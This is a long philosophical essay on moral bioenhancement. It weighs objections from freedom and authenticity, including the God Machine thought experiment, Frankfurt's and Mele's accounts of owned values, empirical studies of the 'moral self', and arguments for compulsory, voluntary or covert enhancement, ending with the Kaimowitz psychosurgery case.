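Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral enhancement leaves a person free whether or not earlier causes can settle what a free person does. If they can, enhancement only changes the causes, so that people do what they believe is good more often, or always. Enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do today, and few would call those people unfree. If freedom instead requires choices that earlier causes don't settle, enhancement can never be fully effective, because a free person can still choose to act against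 her improved motives.

Both halves of this dilemma are open to doubt. If the openness of Anna's choices depends on something in her brain, a powerful enough drug might remove it, and the drug would then be fully effective because it had made her unfree. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism also do not treat all causes alike. Diéguez and Véliz quote Christoph Bublitz, who points out that on one influential version of this view, people are not responsible for acting on preferences that someone else gave them by manipulation. The dilemma therefore shows that enhancement need not reduce freedom, but it does not show that enhancement never could.

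The dilemma also covers only some kinds of enhancement. Persson and Savulescu write throughout about doing "what we take to be good". This fits the man who shouts at his children and already thinks he shouldn't. But suppose Anna believes she does enough for strangers, and the pill changes that belief. She might do what she takes to be good both before and after taking it, so by this standard she is just as free. A drug that convinced her strangers deserve nothing would pass the same test. The dilemma cannot show that either drug respects her freedom, because it concerns only whether she acts on her judgement, whatever that judgement is.

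Harris's argument doesn't cover this case either. He describes the freedom to choose whether to do what we know is good, but a drug that changed Anna's judgement would act earlier, on her beliefs about what is good. With her new beliefs, she could still stay at home with the film and feel guilty about it. She would be free to fall, but the drug would have given her the standard she fell short of. If giving her such a drug wrongs her, it must be because of how she came to hold that standard or because it isn't really hers.

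Persson and Savulescu could reply that they do not want to change anyone's judgement. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they say they want people to feel more sympathy in response to reasons for it, and that good conduct also needs sound judgement. *Moral Blindness* (Harris 2016) accuses them of retreating from their 2008 call for enhancement on a scale that would ensure nobody misused weapons of mass destruction. Harris has a point, because a stronger will would not stop a man who sincerely believes that humanity ought to die. To stop him, someone would have to change his judgement or block his actions. An enhancement modest enough to escape Harris's objection would leave at least some of the eight thousand potential destroyers free to act.

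### The God Machine

Persson and Savulescu explore what blocking would involve in a thought experiment based on an example by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Jones decides to shoot Smith. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black also wants Smith shot, and has arranged to manipulate Jones into doing it if Jones hesitates. Jones doesn't hesitate, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, yet he seems fully responsible for it. Frankfurt concluded that people can be responsible for what they do even when they could not have done otherwise.

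In 2012, Persson and Savulescu imagined a computer, the God Machine, that watches over everybody in a similar way. It monitors every person's mental states and can alter them within nanoseconds without the person noticing. When someone is about to decide, or has just decided, to murder, rape or torture, the machine makes him change his mind or forget the idea. Persson and Savulescu exclude lesser wrongs such as petty theft because they accept that interfering with freedom is bad in itself, and that only preventing something worse can justify it.

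The example challenges Harris's first premise. Suppose a woman dislikes her brother-in-law but never thinks of killing him, so the machine has never touched her mind. She could not have murdered him, but she spares him for the same reasons she would have without the machine. It would be odd to say that her restraint is no longer hers. Persson and Savulescu do not count the machine as a moral enhancement, because it improves nobody's motives. But if they are right about this woman, virtue does not require the ability to do wrong.

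Harris answers with examples of freedoms that people lose without noticing. In one, the authorities cancel your passport without telling you. You are proud of the passport and like knowing that you could travel, but you never try. In another, a seriously ill man has saved enough painkillers to end his life if it becomes unbearable, and someone swaps them for sugar pills. He dies naturally without ever trying to take them. Harris also imagines the machine erasing his Italian while he sleeps. He thinks he would have lost something even if he died before he next had a reason to speak it.

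He also cites John Locke's example of a man who happily stays in a room to talk to a friend, not knowing that the door is locked. Persson and Savulescu say the man stays freely. Locke said he stays voluntarily but is not at liberty to leave. Locke's distinction allows each side to be partly right. The woman with the annoying brother-in-law spares him voluntarily, and the machine doesn't make her decision any less voluntary. But she has lost a liberty, and Harris is right that a person can lose one without knowing it.

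The lost passport and painkillers in Harris's examples matter because their owners might have had good reason to use them. A liberty to torture people differs in that respect, so the examples show that some unused options are valuable, but not that all of them are.

Pugh suggests a better reading of Harris, who has denied that his concern is praise. On this reading, being a moral agent means that one's decisions make a difference to what happens in the world. Under the God Machine, the brother-in-law survives whatever the woman decides. Pugh notes the possible reply that she still controls whether she spares him herself or the machine makes her do it. Most people, it seems, would find that enough of a difference, at least when the alternative is a relative's death.

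The machine would also give somebody power over other people. Robert Sparrow argues in *Better living through chemistry* that it might make people unfree even if it intervened only against immoral choices. He draws on the idea that freedom means not being at another's mercy. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Harris has a similar worry that a machine able to think for itself might decide that sight and sexual pleasure lead people into temptation, and abolish both.

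Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review which acts the machine prevents, although the machine would stop the assembly from ever permitting the torture of innocent people. They compare the arrangement to a social contract, under which people accept laws without becoming slaves. They admit that the machine goes further than laws do, because people can break laws. The assembly would reduce the danger of arbitrary power, but citizens would still depend on a device that could alter the minds of anyone who tried to switch it off.

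### What the lost freedom is worth

Harris sometimes writes about the freedom to do wrong and sometimes about the freedom to choose it. Pugh separates the two with an example from Anthony Burgess's novel *A Clockwork Orange*. Alex, a violent young man, undergoes an aversion therapy called the Ludovico technique. Afterwards, whenever he begins to form a violent intention, he becomes so nauseous that he cannot carry it out. Pugh thinks Alex can still choose violence and the sickness only stops him from acting on his choice, so the prison chaplain is mistaken when he complains that Alex has lost his freedom of choice. Pugh then imagines a revised technique that alters Alex's emotions so that he never decides to be violent. This would take away his freedom to choose violence and, in practice, his freedom to act violently, because he could never choose to use his ability to do so.

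The original technique would not be a moral enhancement on Douglas's definition, because Alex's motives might be as bad as ever. But it has one advantage for consent, which is that Alex knows what has happened to him, resents it and can ask the doctors to reverse it, whereas after the revised technique he might have no complaint. Both versions could also stop him from pulling an attacker off a stranger. This fits Harris's claim that the dispositions behind wickedness are often the ones a moral life requires.

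Other people become safer whichever freedom Alex loses. Specker and colleagues quote the philosopher David DeGrazia, who warns against exaggerating the value of freedom and says that moral behaviour is extremely important "independently of how free it is". Pugh lists DeGrazia among several writers who doubt that losing the freedom to commit extreme violence would be much of a loss to anyone. Persson and Savulescu add that the law already forbids everything the God Machine would prevent, and that the benefit of having no victims would outweigh any loss. Douglas points out that someone who stops a murder restricts the murderer's freedom, and that almost everyone thinks she should stop it.

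Harris gives priority to liberty, and hopes he would have the courage to choose freedom over survival. He is entitled to make that choice for himself, but murder victims lose their freedom along with their lives. Even someone who valued only freedom would have to weigh the freedom murderers lose to the machine against the freedom they would take from others. Persson and Savulescu quote Dostoevsky's Ivan Karamazov, who describes parents abusing their little daughter and asks why anyone should have to know good and evil "when it costs so much".

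The philosopher Michael Hauskeller has tried to explain why freedom might matter more than preventing harm, in a version of the objection he calls the little Alex problem. As Pugh reports it, Hauskeller thinks that engineering someone to think and feel as others wish turns that person into a means to the end of morality. People who saw themselves in this way might stop believing that they were free and equal, a belief on which Hauskeller thinks morality depends. Pugh replies that if this freedom is so valuable, nobody should restrict it by painting cells a calming pink either, and if it is less valuable, preventing serious harm may outweigh it.

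The philosopher John Danaher answers Hauskeller by questioning whether moral freedom is good in itself. He thinks it is more like a catalyst, making good acts better and bad acts worse. If so, losing the freedom to torture is nothing to regret, since freedom only makes torture worse. But something would be missing if Alex helped an old man across the road only because he could do nothing else. Danaher's account seems to fit both judgements, and it explains why Harris's argument is more persuasive about virtue than about crime.

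### Choosing to be connected

Weighing freedom against the interests of victims matters most when a government wants to impose the machine on people. Pugh considers only interventions without consent, because he expects objections based on freedom to be stronger there. Suppose instead that connection is optional, and that Martin, who once nearly strangled his brother in a rage, asks to be connected so that he can never kill him.

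His request removes much of the objection about power, provided he can leave. It also makes his later restraint partly his own achievement. A man who gives his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking deserves some credit for not driving home drunk, even though by then he has no choice. Alex's case is much weaker, because in the novel he agrees to the treatment to get out of prison early, with little idea of what it involves.

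Harris has compared accepting the God Machine to selling or giving yourself into slavery. Persson and Savulescu reply that the machine removes only a small part of a person's freedom, and this seems right, even though Martin would be handing himself over. John Stuart Mill objected to people selling themselves into slavery because they would give up all their later liberty in a single act. Martin would give up the freedom to murder, torture and rape, but he could still choose his job, his friends and his opinions.

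Giving up a freedom can therefore be an exercise of autonomy, if the person understands the loss and accepts it for the sake of something he cares about. He can still be less free afterwards, just as a man who locks himself in a room and posts the key through the letterbox is still locked in. Because Martin consents, nobody wrongs him by connecting him, but he does lose an ability, and whoever connects him should tell him so.

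If Martin could disconnect at any moment, he might do it in the middle of a rage, but if he could never disconnect, his earlier decision would bind him for life. A week's wait between asking to disconnect and being disconnected would avoid both problems, because his rages pass and he would make the final decision calmly. Ulysses contracts are suitable for mania because manic episodes also pass.

A harder problem is that the machine works without anyone noticing, so Martin would not know how often it had stopped him. *Objections to the God machine thought experiment* argues that people under its control could not justifiably praise themselves or others for refraining from grave wrongs. Martin's ignorance would also weaken his consent to remaining connected, since he could not judge whether he still needed the machine or whether it was exceeding its limits. It would be better if the machine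 gave him a daily report of what it had done, and he might be proud if the reports showed that it had not intervened for a year.

The same paper questions whether the machine makes sense, given how beliefs, desires and intentions normally fit together. If Martin still hates his brother and thinks he deserves to die, deleting his decision would solve little, because he might make it again a minute later. The machine could keep deleting the decision, or it could also remove the hatred. But Martin agreed only to lose the ability to kill his brother, and he might be appalled to learn that his consent also covered becoming fond of him.

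### When only the inclination changes

As the doctor describes it, Anna's pill would make some choices more attractive and others less so, without blocking any act or decision. Persson and Savulescu say that a morally enhanced person would find wrongdoing impossible only in the way a good person already does. Most people could not bring themselves to poison a colleague, and few people would say this makes them less free.

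Diéguez and Véliz argue that a well-brought-up person who hardly considers the worst options is no less free than a criminal who considers them all. They also point out that Europe's homicide rate has fallen over the centuries, thanks to things like better education and living standards. It would be absurd, they say, to claim that Europeans became less free because murder was further from their minds. In another example, Jane has a dollar to spend and buys a chocolate. She is no less free in a shop that offers 99 items than in one that offers the same 99 plus a bag of rat poison, which she has no use for.

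These examples are convincing about options a person has no wish to use. But Anna wants some of what the pill would make harder to choose, such as a quiet evening with her family while a stranger goes without help. For her, the pill would be more like removing the chocolate, so she would have more to lose than Jane. This does not show that the pill would make her unfree, since a good upbringing may also make it harder for a child to choose something he enjoys, such as teasing his sister.

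A second reply comes from Persson and Savulescu, who argue that women are on average more altruistic than men and no less free, so making men equally altruistic would not make them less free either. Pugh points out that someone can accept this about women and still object to altering men, if what matters is whether one person controls another's desires. This objection is reasonable if a doctor puts the pill in Anna's coffee, but much weaker if Anna understands what the pill does and asks for it.

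Diéguez and Véliz also think that enhancement can add options. They imagine a woman whose enemy is making her life impossible, and who sees no way out except leaving the city or killing him. If an enhancement reduces her fear and hatred, she may no longer be able to choose murder, but she might notice that she could persuade him or make amends. Compassion could similarly give Anna new options if it led her to notice people she now overlooks. But this benefit is not guaranteed, since a strong feeling can also narrow a person's attention.

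Harris therefore has a serious objection to interventions that block actions or choices, though victims' interests or the person's own consent may outweigh it. His objection to interventions that shift inclinations is much weaker, and depends on how strong the new inclination is. Suppose that after taking the pill, Anna is carrying the money for her mother's operation when a man asks her for help. If she can keep the money, however bad she feels, she can still act on her own judgement. If the pill makes her hand it over even though she knows she shouldn't, she is no longer free to do what is right. Before asking for Anna's consent, the doctor should find out how often the pill has this effect.

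## Whether the changed values are one's own

Values are authentic when they are a person's own, and a person can have either authenticity or freedom without the other. A prisoner who longs to see his daughter is not free to visit her, but nobody doubts that the longing is his own. If a stage hypnotist secretly gave a man a passion for opera, he would buy his tickets freely but might be shocked to learn why he wanted them. Similarly, suppose the pill leaves Anna able to keep the money for her mother's operation, or to see a film instead of visiting her lonely neighbour. She would then act freely, but someone might say that her concern for strangers was not really hers because the pill produced it.

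People often express this worry by saying that an enhanced person would no longer be herself. The US President's Council on Bioethics warned in 2003 that people who improve themselves with biotechnology risk "turning into someone else". In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) argues that much of this worry confuses two kinds of identity. Numerical identity is what makes someone the same individual over time. Narrative identity is a person's conception of herself, including her central values, her implicit autobiography and the people and roles she identifies with. The pill would not destroy Anna and put another woman in her place, which would be terrible. She would still remember her childhood and keep most of her intentions and attitudes. Only her narrative identity would change, and people often change that deliberately.

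This is a good answer to the fear that the pill would end Anna's existence. But she could survive it and still have values that were not her own, so it matters what makes a value someone's own.

### A self to discover or a self to create

On one account, each person has a true self that she did not choose, and her values are authentic if they express it. DeGrazia finds this idea in the philosopher Carl Elliott, who calls it bad faith to discard one's Jewishness, or to move to the city and forget the people back on the farm. On this account, the pill would reveal Anna's true self if she is compassionate by nature and a harsh upbringing has hidden it, but would disguise that self if she is by nature devoted to a few people. Her consent doesn't affect whether the change is authentic, because she can't make compassion part of her true self by agreeing to it.

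It is hard to find out what a person's true self is like. Some patients who stopped taking Prozac after several months said that they had felt fully like themselves only on the drug. Some people with brain stimulators say much the same about stimulation. The Prozac patients might have discovered their true selves or simply preferred being less anxious. DeGrazia calls the idea of a true self independent of a person's self-understanding romantic and rather implausible. He allows that a person may have an essence she did not choose, but that would concern her numerical identity, which the pill does not change.

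DeGrazia is more sympathetic to self-creation, the view that a person's values are her own if she has chosen them in shaping her life. One of his examples is Chris, who has had years of psychotherapy and wants an antidepressant to make him more outgoing and less prone to second-guess his decisions. If Chris autonomously agrees to take it, DeGrazia sees nothing inauthentic in the result. He considers seven traits that people might think should never be altered: psychological style, personality, intelligence, the need for sleep, normal ageing, gender and being human. He argues that most of them are open to change, often because people already change them by accepted means. For example, psychotherapy often aims to alter someone's psychological style, and parents try to make their children more intelligent.

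On this account, the pill would give Anna authentic values if she asked for it, but not if someone slipped it into her coffee. However, if she took it only because a donor had promised to build a hospital in return, she chose the hospital, and the compassion was a side effect. The compassion would be her own only if she later came to value it, as someone who moved to a town for a job might grow to love the place.

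Moral character is not one of DeGrazia's seven traits, although he mentions that someone might define himself as a humanitarian. His reasoning probably applies to moral character too, since people generally approve when a selfish man tries to become kinder. But he suggests that some unglamorous personalities are better left alone because they are closely linked with virtues. Anna's devotion to her family may be a virtue of this kind, which would give her reason to hesitate even if she is entitled to change it.

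### Identifying with a desire

Harry Frankfurt thought that a desire is a person's own in the relevant sense when she identifies with it, meaning roughly that she wants it to be the desire that moves her. Pugh and colleagues explain this with his example of an unwilling drug addict, who wants the drug but also wishes that this desire did not move her to act. The craving is a first-order desire, and the wish is a higher-order desire, or meta-preference. When she gives in, she seems to be overpowered by something alien, even though the craving is in her own mind.

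After taking the pill, Anna sees a stranger in distress and wants to help. On Frankfurt's account, the desire is her own if she is glad to be moved by it. If she feels nagged by it and wishes she could enjoy her evening, it is more like an addict's craving, even though she asked for the pill. Surprisingly, the account also implies that if the doctor had secretly drugged her coffee and she now identified with her compassion, it would be just as authentic as if she had consented. Frankfurt accepted this kind of result, holding that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, how she came to have it does not matter to her responsibility for acting on it.

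Many philosophers doubt this. Pugh and colleagues describe a division between what the philosopher Alfred Mele calls internalists and externalists. Internalists think the right kind of reflection is enough to make a desire authentic, while externalists think the desire must also have the right causal history.

### Implanted values

Mele's best-known case concerns Beth, a talented philosopher who has thought carefully about her life and cares about many things more than philosophy. Her dean wants her to be like a colleague who happily works twelve hours a day. He hires brainwashers, who study the colleague, give Beth the same values without her knowledge and erase any of hers that compete with them. When Beth next reflects on her life, she wholeheartedly approves of spending it on philosophy. She and her colleague now have the same desires and endorse them equally, so Frankfurt has to treat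 them alike. Mele thinks the colleague's values are her own but Beth's are not.

He also describes cases in which manipulation makes a person's values better rather than worse. In one, manipulators give a killer called Chuck the values of an exceptionally kind woman, and he spends a day doing good. Chuck's new motives are far better than his old ones, but it would be odd to praise him for them that evening. So an implanted value can be a great moral improvement and still have the wrong history.

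Mele's account of that history is quite precise. He holds that a person has been compelled to have a value, in a sense that undermines her autonomy, if four things are true:

1. She acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life.
2. As a result, she cannot in practice get rid of it.
3. She did not arrange the bypassing herself.
4. She has never had other values that would support her identifying with it, leaving aside any that also came from bypassing she did not ask for and that she cannot shed.

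If Anna was content with her old values and the doctor put a pill with permanent effects in her coffee, all four would be true of her compassion. If she asked for the pill, the third would be false. Prior consent can therefore supply what Beth's history lacks, so two women with identical brains could differ in whether their values are their own. This seems right, because a man who asks a hypnotist to cure his taste for cigarettes has a better claim to his new indifference than a man whose wife arranged the hypnosis while he slept.

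But consent supplies this history only for changes the person meant to bring about. Anna asked to become more compassionate. If the pill also made her indifferent to music, she might have accepted that risk without choosing the result. Similarly, psychedelic therapy might make Ben, the depressed atheist, spiritual. He arranged to take the drug but not to acquire a faith, so he might reasonably feel that the faith had happened to him. It need not remain alien to him. If he can give it up, the second condition is not met, and if he keeps it after months of reading and argument, it has a better history than it began with.

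Consent also counts for less if someone has tampered with the values behind it. Suppose a charity secretly gave Anna a drug that made her ashamed of caring so little about strangers, and the shame led her to ask her doctor for the pill. She arranged this second change herself, but only because the charity had already changed her values. Mele's fourth condition deals with part of this problem, because it excludes support from values that someone else has implanted.

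### The endorsement regress

Frankfurt's account faces a related difficulty even without a manipulator. If Anna's desire to help strangers is her own because she endorses it through a higher-order desire, something must also make that higher-order desire her own. She might endorse it through a still higher one, but then the same question arises about that desire. The philosopher Gary Watson objected that higher-order desires are only more desires, so it is unclear why they should be any more the person's own than other desires.

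Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series of higher-order desires by committing herself decisively to a desire. He later added that she needs only to be wholehearted, meaning satisfied with her desires, with no wish to change them. This is plausible in ordinary life. A woman who loves her children and is content to love them does not also need to endorse her contentment.

An intervention that changes a person's values makes this difficulty worse, because it may also produce her endorsement of the new values. The pill might make Anna want to help strangers, approve of that desire and trust her judgement in approving of it. It could also remove the inner conflict that would have shown she was not wholehearted. Another level of reflection would not help if the pill had altered that level too. Attitudes the pill left unchanged could reveal the alteration by conflicting with the new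 ones, but if it changed them all consistently, Anna would notice nothing wrong.

The pill might not change all the standards Anna judges by, though. The man who wanted to stop shouting at his children judges his calmer temper by a standard he held before he took the drug, so his approval is good evidence that the change suits him. Anna could do something similar by writing down beforehand the standards she does not expect the pill to affect, such as honesty or keeping promises. If she later finds that her compassion leads her to break promises to her mother, she will have a reason to doubt the change that did not come from the pill. She can check more this way than the regress implies, though not everything.

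Looking further back in a person's history does not avoid the problem, because nobody controls how they get their first values. Anna's affection for her family began before she could reflect on anything. If authentic values had to come only from values a person already controlled, nobody would have any. Mele avoids this result by requiring only that a value not have the wrong sort of history, so its earliest sources need not have been under the person's control.

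None of this makes Anna's consent invalid. Pugh and colleagues report that the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress do not require autonomous decisions to rest on desires the person identifies with, because that would make autonomy too hard to achieve. The conditions Beauchamp and Childress do set are close to the usual ones for valid consent, and Anna can meet them when she asks for the pill. Doubts about authenticity are therefore mostly doubts about what the pill would give her, and she might reasonably refuse it because of them.

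### Which traits people regard as themselves

Psychologists have tested what ordinary people think makes someone the same person. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each participant read either that Jim had not changed or that he had lost one faculty, then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that he was still Jim. The average was 2.3 when nothing had changed, 3.7 when he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his moral conscience.

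Another of their five experiments is very close to Anna's case. They asked 209 people to imagine pills that permanently removed a single trait, and to rate how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. In a further experiment, 79 people imagined meeting a friend after 40 years and rated how much various changes would alter his true self. The averages were:

| Kind of trait | Change caused by the pill (%) | Change in the old friend (%) |
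|---|---|---|
| Moral | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| Personality | 51.8 | 45.3 |
| Desires and preferences | 40.4 | 31.1 |
| Memory | 39.2 | 36.1 |
| Perception | 37.7 | 29.7 |

Losing empathy for other people's suffering scored 64.3%, compared with 21.7% for losing one's memories of commuting to work. Improvements also scored highly, with 73.6% for a pill that removed psychopathy and 57.7% for an old friend who had become empathetic. But losing the ability to recognise one's loved ones scored 69.0%, more than most of the moral changes. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that people care about moral traits because those traits show who would make a good friend or partner, which would also explain the high score for no longer recognising loved ones.

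Feldman and Wong (2025) report a successful replication of the general finding in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, which also compares morality with ideology and religion. The finding's meaning is less clear. The psychologists Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object that participants who say Jim is "not the same person" may mean only that he is very different. Such participants would still expect him to pay his old debts.

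Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tried to answer this objection by asking about obligations. They had 290 people imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger, and that only one of the two patients could be saved. When the patients had lost their moral consciences, 40% of participants said that neither was their loved one, compared with 18% when the patients' minds had not changed. Everett and colleagues conclude that people are judging something like identity, not just similarity. But participants also read that a patient without a conscience no longer cared about the people he used to love, and showed no emotion when the scientist threatened to torture those people. Participants might feel they owed less to such a patient even if they were sure who he was.

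Anna's pill would increase a trait she already has, which is a much smaller change than losing a conscience. Still, whether a moral change is for better or worse seems to matter less than one might expect. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019) reports an experiment with 576 people in which the average rating for identity change was 71.3 when a drug made Jim a good person and 76.3 when it made him a bad one.

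### Why improvement can look like self-discovery

People also tend to believe that a person's true self is good. In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two experiments by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe. Each of the 803 American participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse or in a neutral way, such as coming to prefer cats to dogs. Participants attributed 68% of the good changes to the person's true self, compared with 54% of the bad ones and 37% of the neutral ones.

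Whether a change counted as good depended on the observer. Lee and Feldman had participants rate, on a scale up to 9, how far a change showed the true self emerging. Liberals gave an average of 6.1 to changes in a liberal direction, such as a sexist coming to believe in equality, and 4.9 to changes in a conservative direction, such as an atheist becoming religious. Conservatives gave the liberal changes 5.6 and the conservative changes 6.6. The gaps were larger than in the original experiments.

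These results weaken the first account of authenticity, since people who claim to see someone's true self may partly be seeing their own values. A doctor who admires compassion is likely to think the pill has brought out the real Anna, while her brother, who misses her company, may think it has hidden her. The participants judged other people, but Anna may well judge herself in the same way. If the pill makes her value compassion more, she has a new reason to feel she has become who she always was, whether or not that is true.

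### Enhancing the traits that matter most

The moral enhancements that could do the most good also seem the most threatening to a person's identity. A pill that greatly increased Anna's compassion could do much more good for strangers than one that improved her memory for faces, but it would act on the traits that people treat as most central to who she is. Few people would think that the memory pill made her someone else. Specker and colleagues complained in 2014 that writers on moral bioenhancement had paid remarkably little attention to its risks, including the risk of changes in identity.

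Whether changed values would be their own affects which enhancements people are willing to take. In four studies of young, healthy people, reported in *Preferences for psychological enhancements* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008), participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves than traits such as concentration. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), they rated kindness as the most fundamental of 19 traits and empathy as the second, and their most common worry was about authenticity. Participants who found an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legalised but no more willing to take it themselves, so the reluctance does not seem to have been moral disapproval.

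A change of wording also removed the reluctance. When advertisements described a pill as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, participants became more interested and no longer preferred to enhance less fundamental traits. A doctor could probably make Anna more willing by promising that the pill would bring out her real self. That would be a poor way to get her consent, because he can't know what her real self is like. It would be more honest to tell her that other people may find her changed, and that she may feel more like herself afterwards even if the pill has moved her away from her current values.

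*Investigating the Moral Self* describes research in which people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathic traits gave moral character less special weight when judging identity, and sometimes none. If they judge their own identity the same way, the people with the most room for moral improvement may be the least afraid that it would make them someone else, though they may also see little reason to want it.

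## People who would not consent: pressure, compulsion and secrecy

A person who cares little about others has more room for moral improvement than Anna, but less reason to want it. In the invented two-jobs example, the compassion pill leads Anna to take the charitable job, which costs her 5 units of good and gives strangers 7. With her present weights of 0.7 for her own good and 0.3 for theirs, she counts this as a net loss of 1.4. Suppose Victor's weights are 0.95 and 0.05. For him, the same exchange is a net loss of 4.4. A woman with weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would see a small gain, but she would choose the charitable job even without the pill.

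Voluntary moral bioenhancement has a selection problem, because the people whose motives most need improving have the least reason, by their own values, to volunteer. The most likely volunteers are people who already want to be better, such as a man who is ashamed of shouting at his children.

Surveys suggest that even ordinary people don't give moral improvement a high priority. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), the psychologists Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, and put the same questions to 958 people who knew them well. Both groups wanted less change in moral traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, than in traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This remained true after the researchers allowed for how much of each trait people already had.

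Participants who rated themselves worse on a trait generally wanted to improve it more, but the link was weaker for moral traits. This is some evidence for the selection problem, although dishonest people may not think they are dishonest.

In two later studies, Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) asked 1,818 people to describe one change that would make them more moral. According to PsyPost (2023), participants were more motivated to make changes they thought would benefit themselves. They described changes they could imagine making, not ones they were already working on, and neither survey asked about taking a drug. Berman, a researcher at London Business School who has worked with Sun, says that people want others to be good but seem less interested in becoming better themselves. If he is right, a majority might vote for a compulsory programme that few of them would join voluntarily.

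### Who benefits

Zohny distinguishes prudential value, meaning what is good for a person, from moral value. On the "welfarist" account of enhancement that he discusses, a change to someone's body or mind is an enhancement if it raises her chances of a good life and a disability if it lowers them. He imagines a woman called Beneficent, who takes a drug called Altruix to become a better person. At first her kindness brings her more love and a sense of purpose. Later she sells most of her furniture, gives a kidney to a stranger and cries herself to sleep over other people's suffering. On the welfarist account the drug has now disabled her, even though her motives may be better than ever.

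Beneficent at least chose to take the drug. Zohny also imagines Pido, a paedophile whom the authorities regularly inject against his will. The injections remove his urges to abuse children but make him so depressed that he stops eating and washing. Zohny allows that the injections might be justified, all things considered. But anyone who defends them has to admit that they harm Pido for the sake of other people.

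Doctors sometimes treat unwilling patients for the patients' own good, for example when mania has left someone unable to decide. That justification doesn't apply to Victor, who is competent and contented, and whose life the pill would probably make harder. A government that forced him to take it would have to justify this as it justifies quarantine, on the grounds that he is a danger to others.

### Compulsory or voluntary enhancement

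In their original case for compulsion, a 2008 paper, Persson and Savulescu argued that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in drinking water, because the people who most need it are the least likely to want it. If the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that a handful of people could cause, a programme that attracts only well-meaning people will miss nearly everyone who might cause it.

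Neither fluoridation nor education is a close comparison. Fluoride protects the teeth of the person who drinks it and does not change her values. Education is probably the better precedent because it does change children's values without their consent, but it also gives them reasons that they can later examine and reject.

Compulsion might also fail to stop the people it is meant to stop. Someone planning to release a virus would have a strong motive to avoid the pill or bribe the doctor, so the programme would need monitoring strict enough to catch the most determined evaders, and everyone else would have to live under it too. No existing drug reliably makes people more moral, so a government could not yet reasonably compel anyone to take one.

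The philosopher Vojin Rakić agrees with Persson and Savulescu that moral bioenhancement is important, and that knowing what is right is often not enough to make people do it. But he thinks people should choose enhancement for themselves. In a 2014 paper he accused Persson and Savulescu of a "survival-at-any-cost bias". He argued that survival might not be worth it if humanity could survive only by giving up the freedom that makes human life distinctive. He thinks voluntary enhancement would not restrict freedom, because people would have chosen it freely.

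Voluntary enhancement doesn't reach Victor, which is a more serious difficulty for Rakić than the fact that a free choice can leave someone less free. Voluntary enhancement could even make things worse. Specker and colleagues found several writers who worried that the vicious would exploit the virtuous, and this is more likely if only the virtuous enhance themselves.

Rakić's proposal looks better for harms that millions of fairly decent people cause together, such as climate change. A programme could do some good there even if the most selfish tenth of the population refused to take part. He has also suggested that governments reward people who enhance themselves, for example with lower taxes. Victor might then take the pill for the money. Rewards also raise questions about pressure, which are easier to answer in real cases.

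### Covert enhancement

The bioethicist Parker Crutchfield starts from the compulsory programme and argues in a 2019 paper that, if there is to be one, the government should keep it secret. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A compulsory programme to prevent mass harm is a public health measure, so the ethics of public health should govern it.
2. Public health ethics favours whichever effective programme better protects liberty, equality, autonomy and overall welfare.
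3. An open programme has to make unwilling people comply, which interferes with how they want to live.
4. A secret programme, perhaps using the water supply, has no refusers to punish, and it treats everybody alike.
5. So a secret programme is better than an open one.

The third and fourth steps contain an insight. If officials would hold Victor down and inject him anyway, telling him beforehand only adds fear and humiliation, because he still has no choice.

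But the argument leaves out interference that people do not notice. Harris's example of the cancelled passport suggests that people can lose a liberty without knowing it, and someone who drinks the treated water loses the chance to decide what she will care about. To keep the programme secret, the government would also have to deceive or silence chemists who test the water, journalists who ask questions and officials who resign. That would be a substantial interference with liberty, which an open programme would not need.

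Secrecy also removes three protections that an open compulsory programme could keep. The first is the ability to refuse, because people can't refuse a drug they don't know about. Even when the law openly requires something, people can object in court, apply for an exemption or accept a fine, and if many people refuse, the government has a sign that something may be wrong.

Secrecy also prevents later review. If the drug affected people in opposite ways, as oxytocin seemed to in one small experiment, it would make some more selfish, and neither they nor their doctors would know why. A woman who became depressed might take a second drug that interacted badly with the first. Voters could not judge the programme at an election, which would leave the few officials who knew about it to judge their own work.

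Finally, secrecy would make mistakes much harder to correct. People who know when an open programme changed them can compare themselves with old letters or ask their friends. If the programme were secret, they would not know that anything had happened, so they would have no reason to check and could not say whether they approved of the change. Their friends would have changed as well.

Crutchfield argues that if moral bioenhancement should be compulsory, it should also be secret. One can accept this reasoning and still reject secret enhancement, by rejecting compulsion. Many readers will think they have good reason to do that if compulsion leads to drugging the water supply.

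### The Kaimowitz case

Courts have had to consider interventions on people who could not easily refuse. In 1972, two doctors at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit planned a state-funded experiment on men with uncontrollable aggression, to compare surgery on the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear and anger, with cyproterone acetate, a drug that counteracts male hormones. Michigan had detained their first candidate, known in court as John Doe, for about 17 years as a "criminal sexual psychopath", after he was charged with murdering and raping a student nurse at a hospital where he was a patient. He signed a consent form, and two committees approved the operation.

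Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal aid lawyer, heard about the plan, told a newspaper and sued. The court ruled that Doe's detention was unconstitutional, and Doe then withdrew his consent. The judges went on to hold, in *Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health* (1973), that people detained against their will in mental institutions could not give valid consent to experimental psychosurgery.

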